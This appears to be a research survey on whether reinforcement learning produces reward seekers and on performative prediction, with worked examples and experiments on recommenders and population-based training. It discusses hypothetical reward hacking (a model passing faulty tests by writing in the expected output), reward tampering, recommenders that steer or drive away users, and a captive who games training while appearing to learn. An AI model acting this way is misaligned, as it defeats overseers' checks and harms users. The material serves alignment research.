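Critics of Turner accept that trained systems do not seek reward by definition, but many think training will favour reward seeking anyway. A system that understands its situation can follow the rule "do what I expect to score well", which scores higher than "do the task" whenever the two differ. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 programming tasks, 50 of which have incorrect tests. A model that always writes correct programs passes 950 tasks, but one that works out what each test will accept passes all 1,000, so training will favour it. Critics therefore say a system would learn to care about the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in training, which is a very strong condition.

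Defenders reply that the task and the reward may match closely in a system's first training examples, so the system may come to care about the task. By the time it encounters a faulty test, it may be capable enough to foresee where seeking reward would lead and avoid doing so. They say this outcome is possible but not guaranteed.

A system could also pass the 50 faulty tests with a collection of separate tricks, without thinking about reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to study when training would favour general reasoning about reward over such tricks. It divides a system's attempts into those that reason about how they will be graded and those that don't. The kind that scores better becomes more common, much as in the calculation above, and each kind also improves with practice. What a system learns in one training environment partly carries over to similar ones.

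Training in a single environment can favour either local tricks or reasoning about reward. If the tricks start out better or improve quickly, they become dominant before reasoning about reward has had enough practice. With many environments, a trick for one is little use in another, but working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. In this model, enough variety makes reasoning about reward dominate, even if it was rare at first, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the tricks do.

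Turner had raised the same possibility in 2022, noting that many different tasks might all reinforce thinking about reward, while each task reinforced its own special skills only narrowly. The result is still a hypothesis about real systems. *Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that practice at the task doesn't help a system that also thinks about the grader. In this model, seeking reward means reasoning about the grading, which can lead to good work if the grading is good and doesn't imply that the system would tamper with anything.

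### Systems that use reward as they run

Another criticism is that the type of training algorithm doesn't determine what the trained system does. Suppose a developer uses a simple policy-gradient method to train a small network with no memory to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. The network learns to pull the left lever. If the developer then stops training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left and gets nothing. This is just what Turner describes, since reward has created a habit that no longer depends on reward.

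Now the developer uses the same method to train a network that has a memory and can see its past rewards, and swaps the levers from time to time. After a swap, this network might pull the wrong lever five times and then change to the other one. It does this even when its parameters are frozen. A model-free training algorithm has produced a system that keeps track of where reward comes from and acts on that information.

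This is a good reason not to use the name of a system's training algorithm to infer what the system pursues. But like Cohen's example of the unfamiliar video games, it doesn't show that the network would forge a payout if it could.

Some systems need no learned motive to optimise reward, because their designers program them to search for it. Turner accepts that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search over an explicit reward. A simple case is a program that has a language model write 16 answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. If one of the answers fools the reward model, the program will tend to pick it, even though no update has reinforced that kind of answer. The reply to Gao, that updates reinforce only what has already happened, does not apply here.

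### Developers keep what scores well

Developers also choose which training methods to keep. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) agrees that a policy trained by current methods need not act to maximise its reward function, but adds that the people who design the methods are trying to build systems that get high reward. They also want methods that run efficiently and work on many tasks, and they drop those that do badly. The essay's guess is that Dreamer, a general method designed to score well in many settings, would produce a policy more like a reward maximiser than would a method chosen only to produce policies for study.

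Turner replied in the comments that this human selection was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. That may be true, but selection can favour policies that influence an input even if they don't care about reward. Developers who keep whichever training method gives the best accuracy could end up with one whose recommenders drive away unpredictable users, like the company that copied the most accurate of its 20 recommenders.

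The essay ends with a thought experiment about a system that exploits its training without valuing the score. Aliens train a captive human to predict alien text, and after each mistake they operate on the captive's brain to make the right answer more likely. One alien carelessly leaves the answers in view. The captive copies them, with an occasional deliberate mistake, to avoid surgery and get the training over with. The aliens think they have an extraordinary predictor, but the captive has learned little and has no interest in predicting alien text.

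A commenter objected that the captive starts with human goals, while a network starts with none. This objection is strongest for a network that starts from random parameters, and weaker for a language model, which may already have picked up dispositions from the text it was trained on before reinforcement learning.

### Models that fall short of their objective

All these arguments reject the assumption that training produces a system that does what its objective rewards. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and argue that it almost never holds. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

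excess error = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Suppose the best conceivable program would misclassify 2% of new images, and the best network of the chosen size would misclassify 3%. The difference of 1 percentage point is the approximation error. The network that best fits the training examples misclassifies 5%, and the additional 2 points are the estimation error, which arises because the examples are a limited sample. Training stops before it finds that network and produces one that misclassifies 6%, which adds an optimisation error of 1 point. The three errors add up to an excess error of 4 points.

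Maier and colleagues treat each part of the error as zero or more, but the optimisation error can be negative, since stopping training early sometimes gives better results on new data. The total cannot be negative, because no program can beat the best conceivable one, so their conclusion that real models fall short of the best possible score still holds. They consider the estimation error the most important part, because a limited sample changes what the network learns to do. For example, a network that has seen insects only on leaves may fail to recognise one on a different background.

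Turner uses the gap between objective and system to argue that people should worry less about reward maximisers. Maier and colleagues use it to argue for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI. They cite theorems about the difference between a measured score and what developers really want. If very large differences are more common than very large successes, selecting for ever higher scores will mostly select models with large differences, and the models can get worse at what developers want as their scores rise. Nobody can predict when this will begin, because nobody can write down exactly what developers want.

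The theorems cover particular families of probability distributions, so it remains a conjecture that general-purpose AI is in the bad case. How far a system falls short of the best possible outcome is also weak evidence about whether it optimised the inputs. A recommender that is 4 points below the best possible accuracy may have fallen short because it didn't drive users away, or it may have driven them away and made its mistakes elsewhere.

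Maier and colleagues describe a further complication but leave it out of their main argument. When a system changes its own data, its objective depends on its current parameters, so the best parameters shift during training. Whether the system learns to exploit this depends on which of its effects the training updates can account for.

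## Which causal routes a training update can follow

Training software calculates each update from a record of the system's output, what followed, and the resulting loss or reward. An update can teach a system to influence an input only if the calculation gives credit for that influence. A few lines of calculus show when the calculation does this for a model that affects its own data.

### Two terms in the slope of the loss

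Let θ stand for the model's parameters, z for a piece of data such as one user's click, and ℓ(z;θ) for the loss on that piece. Because the model affects its data, the probability of meeting z also depends on θ. Call that probability p_θ(z). The true loss is the average loss on the data that the model meets after deployment:

L(θ) = Σ p_θ(z) × ℓ(z;θ)

The sum runs over every possible z. Changing θ changes the loss on each z and also changes how often each z turns up, so the slope of the true loss has two terms:

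∇L(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z;θ)] + E[ℓ(z;θ) ∇log p_θ(z)]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and E is an average over the data the model produces. The formula follows from the product rule and the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, which turns the second sum into an average. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) derive a version of it in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*.

The term E[∇ℓ(z;θ)] holds the data fixed and measures how a change in θ would improve the fit. The term E[ℓ(z;θ) ∇log p_θ(z)] accounts for the model's effect on the data. The factor ∇log p_θ(z) is the relative rate at which z becomes more common as θ rises, so the term favours changes that make low-loss data more common. We call these the learning term and the steering term, after the split between learning and steering in the survey *Performative Prediction*.

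Ordinary supervised training follows only the learning term. The software takes a batch of records, treats every z as fixed, and averages ∇ℓ(z;θ) over the batch. The steering term requires the data that would have arrived under slightly different parameters, which the records do not contain.

As an example, suppose an app forecasts how many minutes late a train will be, and always shows the same number θ, somewhere between 0 and 2. The train is on time on average, so its lateness has mean 0. But a forecast of delay makes the station staff more careful, and arrivals become less erratic, so the variance of the lateness is 2 − θ. With squared error, the expected loss is the squared distance of the forecast from the mean, plus the variance:

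L(θ) = θ² + (2 − θ)

The learning term is the slope with the variance held fixed, which is 2θ. The steering term is −1 because each extra minute of forecast delay lowers the variance by 1. The full slope is the sum of the two terms, 2θ − 1.

| Forecast θ | Error from missing the mean | Variance | True loss | Learning term | Full slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 0 |
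| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Training lowers θ while the slope it follows is positive, and stops when the slope reaches zero. It settles at θ = 0, where the loss is 2, if it follows the learning term alone, and at θ = 0.5, where the loss is 1.75, if it follows both terms. Ordinary training would even move an app away from the better forecast if it started there. At 0.5, the app would collect records in which the lateness averages 0, so each update would lower the forecast, the staff would relax, and the true loss would rise from 1.75 to 2.

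A developer who wants to include the steering term in an update has to estimate it. Izzo and colleagues propose a method that compares data from several successive deployments, works out how the data shift as the parameters change, and adds the estimated effect to the usual update. The developer has to know the general form of the data's distribution, for instance that it is a bell curve whose mean moves. A supervised loss function therefore does not by itself rule out steering, which depends on how the software calculates the update.

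### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named these two resting points in a 2020 paper whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*. A model is *performatively stable* if it best fits the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower true loss. In the train example, the stable forecast is 0 and the optimal one is 0.5. The survey compares stable models to echo chambers because the data such a model generates give no reason to replace it, even if another model would do better.

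An example from Izzo and colleagues is mathematically the same as the problem of a seller whose output moves the market price. Suppose the price is 0.4 − q when the seller offers a quantity q. Revenue is then q × (0.4 − q), which peaks at 0.04 when q = 0.2. A seller who treats the price as given will keep offering more as long as the price is above zero, and so settles at q = 0.4, twice the optimal quantity, where revenue is zero.

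Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which the stable model is the worst one available. The parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the data z always equal 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining on the data from one model gives a new θ that is three quarters of the old one, so θ shrinks towards the stable model at 0. But substituting z = 0.75θ gives a true loss of θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Each round of retraining therefore increases the true loss, even though it finds the best fit to the latest data.

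When a model has little influence on its data, the two kinds of model are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between them that shrinks in proportion to that influence, provided the loss is sharply curved around its minimum. The gap can also vanish when the influence is large. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows that under squared error there is no gap if the model shifts only the average of the data and can match any average, because shifting an average it can already match doesn't reduce its loss. If the model also changes the spread, as the train app does, a gap opens. In the paper's one-parameter case, if the spread grows by 0.5 for each unit of θ and the average stays fixed, retraining ends with a loss 25% above the optimum.

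For yes-or-no outcomes, moving the average also changes the spread, because a lopsided coin is easier to predict than a fair one. Perdomo and colleagues use such a coin as their main example. In the recommender's terms, suppose the chance that a football fan clicks on a match report is

0.6 + 0.3 × (predicted chance − 0.5)

because a higher prediction earns the report a better position on the page. The stable prediction is about 64%, and the fan does click 64% of the time. The optimal prediction is 75%, and the fan then clicks 67.5% of the time. The exaggerated prediction has the lower squared error, 0.225 against 0.230, because it pushes the fan towards more predictable behaviour and the gain outweighs the loss of accuracy.

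A system that maximises its score after deployment therefore has a reason to misreport. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring prediction almost never matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the prediction is published. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. A designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the misreporting as small as desired when there are two possible outcomes, but no rule achieves this in general when there are three or more.

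In *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson describe supervised updates as having a "stop-gradient" (a programming term) in front of the world. The updates use the outcome but treat it as a constant when calculating slopes, even if the prediction influenced it. Training this way moves towards predictions that come true, whereas training on the same score without the stop-gradient moves towards the performative optimum. They consider the first kind of predictor safer because it forecasts the outcome without choosing one that improves its score. But they warn that a trained model may behave differently on questions unlike those it trained on, and that a prediction which comes true can still bring about something bad.

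Training on live data does not by itself bring in the steering term. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) studies a model that learns from one example at a time and is redeployed after every update, so each new example already reflects the model's latest influence. But each update takes the newest example as given, regardless of what produced it, and under the usual assumptions training still converges to the stable model.

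A recommender that learns online influences the data it is trained on, so it may well change its users. But a plain supervised update does not compare the users it has with the users it could have had. If accuracy rises because users who are hard to predict have left, the update does not train the recommender to drive away more of them.

### Inputs that move without any pressure to move them

A system that follows only the learning term can still have a large effect on its inputs. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of an app that predicts travel times, where drivers avoid a route if the app predicts a slow journey. Suppose rain would add 10 minutes if nobody reacted, and each minute of predicted delay keeps away enough drivers to shorten the journey by a quarter of a minute. The stable prediction is a delay of 8 minutes, which is also the actual delay once drivers react, so the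 app has shortened the journey by 2 minutes. In this example the stable prediction is also the optimal one, so the app could not have scored better by changing the traffic.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies the same process when the model's influence is large. A video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and shows those with high predictions more prominently, which raises their watch time. The average watch time is then

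a × signal + b × prediction

The signal is something about the video that does not depend on the model, such as its quality. The number a is the strength of the signal, and b is the strength of the feedback from the prediction. Retraining with squared error replaces the old prediction with the average it produced:

next prediction = a × signal + b × last prediction

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, if the model's prediction starts at 0, it rises to 0.2 times the signal, then 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and settles at 0.4. In general, it settles at a/(1 − b) times the signal. Without feedback, people would have watched for 0.2 times the signal. The model has doubled their watch time, although no update gave it credit for longer viewing. An update that did would have had a different objective.

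Whether the process settles depends on the feedback. In this example, it settles from any starting point if and only if b lies between −1 and 1. At b = 1.5, predictions starting from 0 run 0.2, 0.5, 0.95, 1.625 and keep growing. Developers can restore convergence by adding a penalty on large predictions. If the penalty is d times the square of the prediction, the process settles whenever the absolute value of b is below 1 + d. The prediction then settles at a/(1 + d − b) times the signal, which is 0.4 again when b = 1.5 and d = 1.

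For other loss functions, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

sensitivity < curvature ÷ responsiveness

Sensitivity is how far the data move per unit of change in the parameters. Curvature is the minimum curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters, and responsiveness is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data change. If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In an extreme case, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model's predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

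Hardt concludes that retraining eventually settles on quality even if a click is 10% the quality of the item and 90% the platform's ranking. With these weights (a = 0.1 and b = 0.9), the model does converge to exactly the signal, though the influence of its starting point fades by only a tenth each round. If only the order of the items matters, rescaling the predictions before each deployment recovers the signal's order from almost any start, however strong the positive feedback.

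This conclusion depends on feedback being equally strong for every item. Under Hardt's formula for unequal feedback, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose one video has a signal worth 0.20 and feedback of 0.5, and another has a weaker signal worth 0.15 but feedback of 0.7, perhaps because its audience watches whatever is at the top of the page. Through retraining alone, the first settles at 0.20/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4 and the second at 0.15/(1 − 0.7) = 0.5, so the video with the weaker signal ranks higher.

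Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If each round's data are 10% real and 90% generated by the latest model, the model's distance from the real distribution shrinks by a tenth each round and halves in about seven. If developers instead keep all earlier text in one pool and add new text in the same proportions, the distance shrinks far more slowly. In the long run, halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Both results assume unlimited data and perfect fitting, so they are a poor guide to how fast a real model would recover.

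A result can be harmful even without pressure towards it. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers withdraw their money if the forecast is high. In their formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each produce a run with exactly the forecast probability. If each forecast is repeatedly replaced with the probability it produced, any start below 60% leads to 10%, and any start above 60% leads to 90%. Starting at 70% instead of 50% would therefore make a run likely, even though no update favoured one.

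### What a policy gradient credits

Reinforcement learning gives the steering term a much larger role. The policy picks its actions at random, with probabilities that training adjusts. Let π_θ(a|s) be the probability of action a in situation s, and let R be the total reward in an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task. The slope of the expected reward is

∇J(θ) = E[R × Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)]

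The sum is over the steps of the episode. Policy-gradient methods estimate this slope from sampled episodes and move θ along it. This makes actions that come with high reward more likely.

The formula is the steering term with reward in place of loss and a whole episode in place of z. There is no learning term, because once an episode is over its reward no longer depends on θ. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probability of each action and the world's probability of each response. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the world's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't contain θ. The software therefore only has to try actions and add up the reward that follows, without a model of how users, cameras or reward programs react.

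Choosing actions at random reveals their effect on reward, just as random assignment in a medical trial reveals the effect of a treatment. If a policy chooses between two posts at random for the same kind of user, a lasting difference in average reward must come from the posts. An action unrelated to the reward may get credit in one episode by luck, but over many episodes that credit averages out.

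The train app shows how reinforcement learning differs from supervised training. Suppose the app treats its forecast as an action, randomly shows 0 on some days and 0.5 on others, and receives minus the squared error as its reward. The average squared error is 2 when it shows 0 and 1.75 when it shows 0.5, so a policy gradient makes 0.5 more likely. A supervised update on the same days would lower the 0.5 forecast, because the lateness averages 0. Treutlein and Hudson make this point in general, and add that Q-learning, which estimates the reward that follows each action, also leads to the performative optimum.

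The update formula does not record how an action raised the reward. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the update receives a list of moves and a total reward. If an agent that stepped on a setting tile earned 3 per step and one that delivered the diamond properly earned 1, the update strengthens the first agent's moves. To block this route, developers must deliberately change the calculation. One such change is decoupled approval, in which they sample the action the agent takes separately from the action they ask a supervisor to judge. This puts a stop-gradient in front of the approval.

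A training update credits an action only for reward that arrives before the episode ends. Suppose a calm post leads to an average of 0.5 clicks now and 0.5 at the user's next visit, while a polarising post leads to 0.4 now and 0.8 at the next visit. If an episode covers both visits, the polarising post earns 1.2 against 1.0, and training makes it more common. If an episode ends after the first visit, the calm post earns 0.5 against 0.4, and training makes that one more common, even though each post has the same effect on the user whichever episode length is used.

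An action also has to do better than the alternatives to get credit. This is explicit in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a version that samples 16 answers to each prompt. It calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the average reward of the other 15 from the answer's own reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose one answer passes a faulty test by writing in the expected output, and the other 15 fail. The one that cheated gets an advantage of 4, and each of the others gets about −0.27. If the other 15 had passed honestly, all 16 rewards would be equal and the cheating would get no credit.

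GRPO can also strengthen features that correlate with success without causing it. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), it strengthens any feature that is more frequent among the successful answers to a prompt than among the failed ones. This comparison filters out some accidental features, because those equally common in both groups are neither strengthened nor weakened. A simpler method that trains only on the successful answers reinforces all their features, including the accidental ones.

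Training may also change behaviour that has no effect on reward. The model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* wrote almost entirely in the native script of each Indian language before reinforcement learning, and its developers warn that a convention like this can quickly disappear if no reward depends on it. A policy gradient favours actions for their effects on reward, but many behaviours share the network's parameters, so an update that favours one behaviour can change others. Observing a change after training is therefore not enough to show that the change increased reward.

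### Behaviour that training never tries

The average in the policy-gradient formula covers every possible episode, but software can average only over the episodes that it runs. Suppose a policy tampers with its reward once in a million episodes. In a training run of 100,000 episodes, the expected number of cases is

100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1

About nine runs in ten would contain no tampering, and their updates would be the same whether tampering earned 3 points or 3 million. In a run of 10 million episodes, the expected number of cases is 10, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. The expected number also depends on how many opportunities each episode contains. An agent that takes 1,000 steps per episode, with a one-in-a-million chance of tampering at each step, would be expected to tamper about 100 times in the shorter run.

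A single case is usually not enough. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how GRPO changes a behaviour's weight, on a logarithmic scale, with each batch:

gain per batch = constant × share of attempts × average advantage

A rare behaviour contributes to few updates, so it grows slowly at first even if it earns a very high reward. If its advantage stays the same, a behaviour that starts in one attempt in 10,000 takes almost a hundred times as long to become common as one that starts in one attempt in 100. Rarity slows growth much less in models where each round multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The developers of Beam report that they could more accurately predict how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning by combining their starting frequency with their advantage. By the same formula, average reward rises only while some attempts score better than others,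 and it levels off at about what the best of several attempts could achieve.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how the starting frequency of a behaviour affects whether a model learns it. The researchers rewarded language models only for producing one line from a film. A model that initially produced the line about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after some 40 training steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. The two models differ in more than their starting frequency, so these numbers don't mark a general threshold. The better evidence comes from models that the researchers altered beforehand. Those trained to produce the line learned quickly, and those trained to avoid it failed.

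The limit disappears when partial success earns partial reward. Clay and colleagues also tried a reward based on how many letters of the output would have to change to match the target line. With this reward, models could learn behaviour they had almost never produced before, because each small improvement was common enough to sample and earned slightly more reward than the last.

How easily training produces a behaviour therefore depends as much on whether partial steps earn reward as on how rare the finished behaviour is. A policy gradient could teach a recommender to drive away unpredictable users, because each departure raises accuracy a little. It may never teach the recommender to take over the reward program if only a complete takeover earns reward. Variety in training also matters. In the model from *Physics of RL*, the variety needed for reasoning about reward to become dominant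 rises roughly as a power of how rare that reasoning is at first.

### Five conditions

Together, the derivation and the sampling limit give conditions under which an ordinary training update favours influence on an input. Some of these conditions don't apply to a planner, which can choose a plan it has never tried, or to an outer process that keeps whichever trained system scores best after deployment. Influence can also arise as a by-product when the conditions aren't met, as long as the system can affect the input.

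- **A causal path.** The system's output must affect the input, and the input must affect the objective. A weather forecaster may want sunshine for its score, but no forecast produces any.
- **Sampled variation.** Training must try outputs that affect the input differently, and the update must compare the scores that followed. Supervised training on live data fails this condition, because it never makes the comparison.
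- **An effect inside the credited period.** The gain must arrive before the episode ends, and soon enough for discounting not to wipe it out. The longer the period, the more slow effects on people it takes in.
- **A live input.** The input must still be able to change when the system acts. Last year's clicks cannot, and neither can a user's preferences if the software calculates reward from a copy saved before training.
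- **A net gain.** The influence must raise the score by more than the alternatives that training samples, after subtracting whatever it costs. A recommender that loses five clicks today to gain three next week has met every other condition and will still learn to leave its users alone.

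## Experiments that keep the objective and change the training algorithm

The five conditions apply to a single training update. Developers often add a second process that compares several trained systems and keeps the best, which may select for influence that no single update would reinforce. Krueger and colleagues tested this by keeping the loss or reward fixed and changing only the training algorithm. They built two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly exploit any incentive revealed in training, which makes good behaviour easier to interpret than it would be in a large system.

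### A prediction that makes the next one easier

In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. The second number has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly 0. The learner can therefore make the first number easier to predict at the next step by making a slightly worse prediction for the second number now.

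The expected loss per step, adding the squared errors on the two numbers, is

- predicting 0 for both: σ² + 1
- predicting just over 0.5 for the second: 0 + (1 + 0.5²), or just over 1.25

If σ² is 1, the influencing learner's loss is about 1.25 and the straightforward learner's is 2. The influencing learner has the lower loss whenever σ² is clearly above 0.25.

Plain gradient descent still settles on 0 because, as with the train forecast, its updates take the variance as given.

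The influence is also harder to find than it was there, because it has no effect until the learner's prediction passes 0.5. A smaller step towards it, such as a prediction of 0.4, only adds 0.16 to the loss.

### A game against the agent's own last move

The reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent plays against its own previous move.

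| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. If the next reward counted for more than half as much as the current one, cooperating would be the better choice. But the researchers set the discount factor to 0, so only the current reward counts and the agent should defect. They treat cooperation as failure because it means the agent is giving up reward now to put itself in a better situation later.

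Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, learned to defect. Each action gets credit only for the reward at that step. That reward includes a bonus if the agent cooperated on the previous step, but the agent receives the bonus whatever it does now, so over many steps the bonus favours neither action.

### Adding selection to the training

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method that trains many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it ranks them by performance and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It then makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The ordinary updates are the inner loop, and the selection is the outer loop. In both tests, the outer loop ranked learners only by their loss or reward on the last step of the interval.

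The learners almost never exploited their influence without the outer loop. Large populations often did when it was added, both by predicting above 0.5 and by cooperating, even though the loss and reward functions were the same.

Larger populations failed more often, as the researchers had expected, because they are more likely to contain an unusual learner for selection to copy. For example, if one learner in 1,000 has the habit, a population of 10 has about a 1% chance of including such a learner, a population of 100 about 10%, and a population of 1,000 about 63%. Shorter intervals between rounds of selection also led to more failures. The inner loop trains learners back towards the short-sighted behaviour during these intervals, so selection has to act often to overcome it.

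Population-based training also produced cooperation at an interval of 1, when it ranks learners after every step. The cooperation therefore doesn't seem to depend on the outer loop taking later rewards into account, as it does at longer intervals. If the interval is 10 steps, for example, a learner's last reward partly depends on what it did on the ninth.

Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. Each round of selection copies the best agent onto the worst, and there are no ordinary updates. The table continues their example under the same rules.

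| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 1 onto 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 2 onto 1 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto 1 (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto 2 |

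After agent 2 has one more bad step, all five agents are cooperating again. Defecting raises an agent's reward for one step, but from then on the defectors' own past moves lower their rewards, and they rank below the cooperators. Selection compares rewards from only one step at a time. It still favours cooperation because an agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, which raises its current reward.

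The researchers therefore suspected two separate causes, optimising reward over a longer period and this correlation between an agent's present and past policies. They tested each in an algorithm that lacked the other. To isolate the effect of the longer period, they replaced the selection step with a second REINFORCE learner, which adjusted the parameters to raise total reward over the interval. This produced cooperation only at intervals longer than 1. To isolate the effect of the correlation, they used an algorithm with no outer loop.

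### Why Q-learning sometimes cooperates

That algorithm was simple Q-learning. The agent keeps an average of the rewards it has received after each action. It picks between the two actions at random a tenth of the time and otherwise takes the one with the higher average, so it takes that action 95% of the time overall. The discount factor was again 0.

If the agent's last move were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the agent would defect. But the agent has usually just made whichever move it currently favours. Most of the rewards it averages for cooperating are therefore 0, and most of those it averages for defecting are −½.

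A rough calculation, which ignores the moments when the agent changes its favourite, gives these averages:

| Share of past steps on which it favoured cooperating | Average after cooperating | Average after defecting | Favourite now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.95 | −0.45 | Defecting |
| 50% | −0.10 | −0.41 | Cooperating |
| 94% | −0.05 | −0.05 | Tied |
| 99% | −0.05 | 0.31 | Defecting |

An agent that has mostly cooperated finds that an occasional defection earns a high reward. It switches to defecting, but as its defections start to follow other defections, their average reward falls until it switches back. The calculation predicts that the agent will stay near the point where cooperating and defecting have equal average rewards, and will cooperate about 89% of the time. It also predicts a tipping point at about 6% cooperation, below which the agent keeps defecting.

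This matches the results well. In three of the five runs in Krueger and colleagues' main figure, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs that includes those five, 10 agents mostly cooperated and the other 20 learned to defect. For the agents that mostly cooperated, both averages stayed near −0.07.

The failure depended on a special start. The researchers gave the agent one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it isn't evidence that Q-learning usually fails in this way.

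Krueger and colleagues extended some runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000 and still found cooperation, though they had no proof that it would last. Economists have since studied a similar effect between two Q-learners, because pricing programs that learn to cooperate can keep prices high. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, simulated two agents that each decide whether to put $2 into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual, but when the factor was high, the agents mostly contributed, and their estimates for the two actions were nearly tied. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes the same kind of tie, which exists only for some combinations of exploration rate and reward for cooperating.

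Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that in a class of such games this cooperation eventually breaks down if the agents keep exploring. This can take an extremely long time, which rises steeply with the weight the agents give to later rewards. Their theorem covers two players, not an agent playing against its own past, so it doesn't settle what would happen in the Krueger test. Still, it makes 50,000 steps look like weak evidence that the cooperation is permanent.

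Both pairs of economists also identify a remedy, which is to update the estimates for all actions together, including those the agent did not take. In the game against the agent's own last move, defecting yields ½ more reward than cooperating, whatever the agent did before. An agent that recorded both possible rewards at every step would therefore always rate defecting ½ higher, and the tie could not arise. The remedy requires knowing the reward the other action would have produced, which a recommender usually can't observe.

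### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also tested population-based training in their simulated recommender, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, most often from one of the more loyal types. A small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. The user's interest in the top article's topic then rises, and the loyalty of their type changes depending on how much the top article interested them.

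The researchers trained 20 learners at a time, each with its own copy of the users, and repeated the experiment 20 times with and without selection. Every 10 steps, they selected learners based on accuracy. Selection made accuracy rise faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. In typical runs, one type of user made up almost the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

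Faster drift in interests would be weak evidence on its own, because better predictions also speed it up as a by-product. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners at the same accuracy. The learners under selection caused less drift than the others below about 60% accuracy, and more above it. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive that selection had revealed.

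This is reasonable evidence that selection did more than improve the predictions. But the comparison is hard to interpret because accuracy partly depends on how the users changed. Two recommenders might both score 70%, one because it predicts well and the other because its audience has become uniform. The researchers were looking for that difference, but it could also arise if selection copied learners that happened to have easy audiences. A clearer test would give the trained recommenders identical new users and measure how much each one changed them.

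The result also depended on the simulation's settings. It held when the user types were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than individual interests. The researchers call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality and stress that they built the influence on users into it. The simulation can show that selection strengthens an effect that already exists, but not how large that effect is on a real platform.

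### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step, so when a learner improves its copy, the next learner there gets the benefit.

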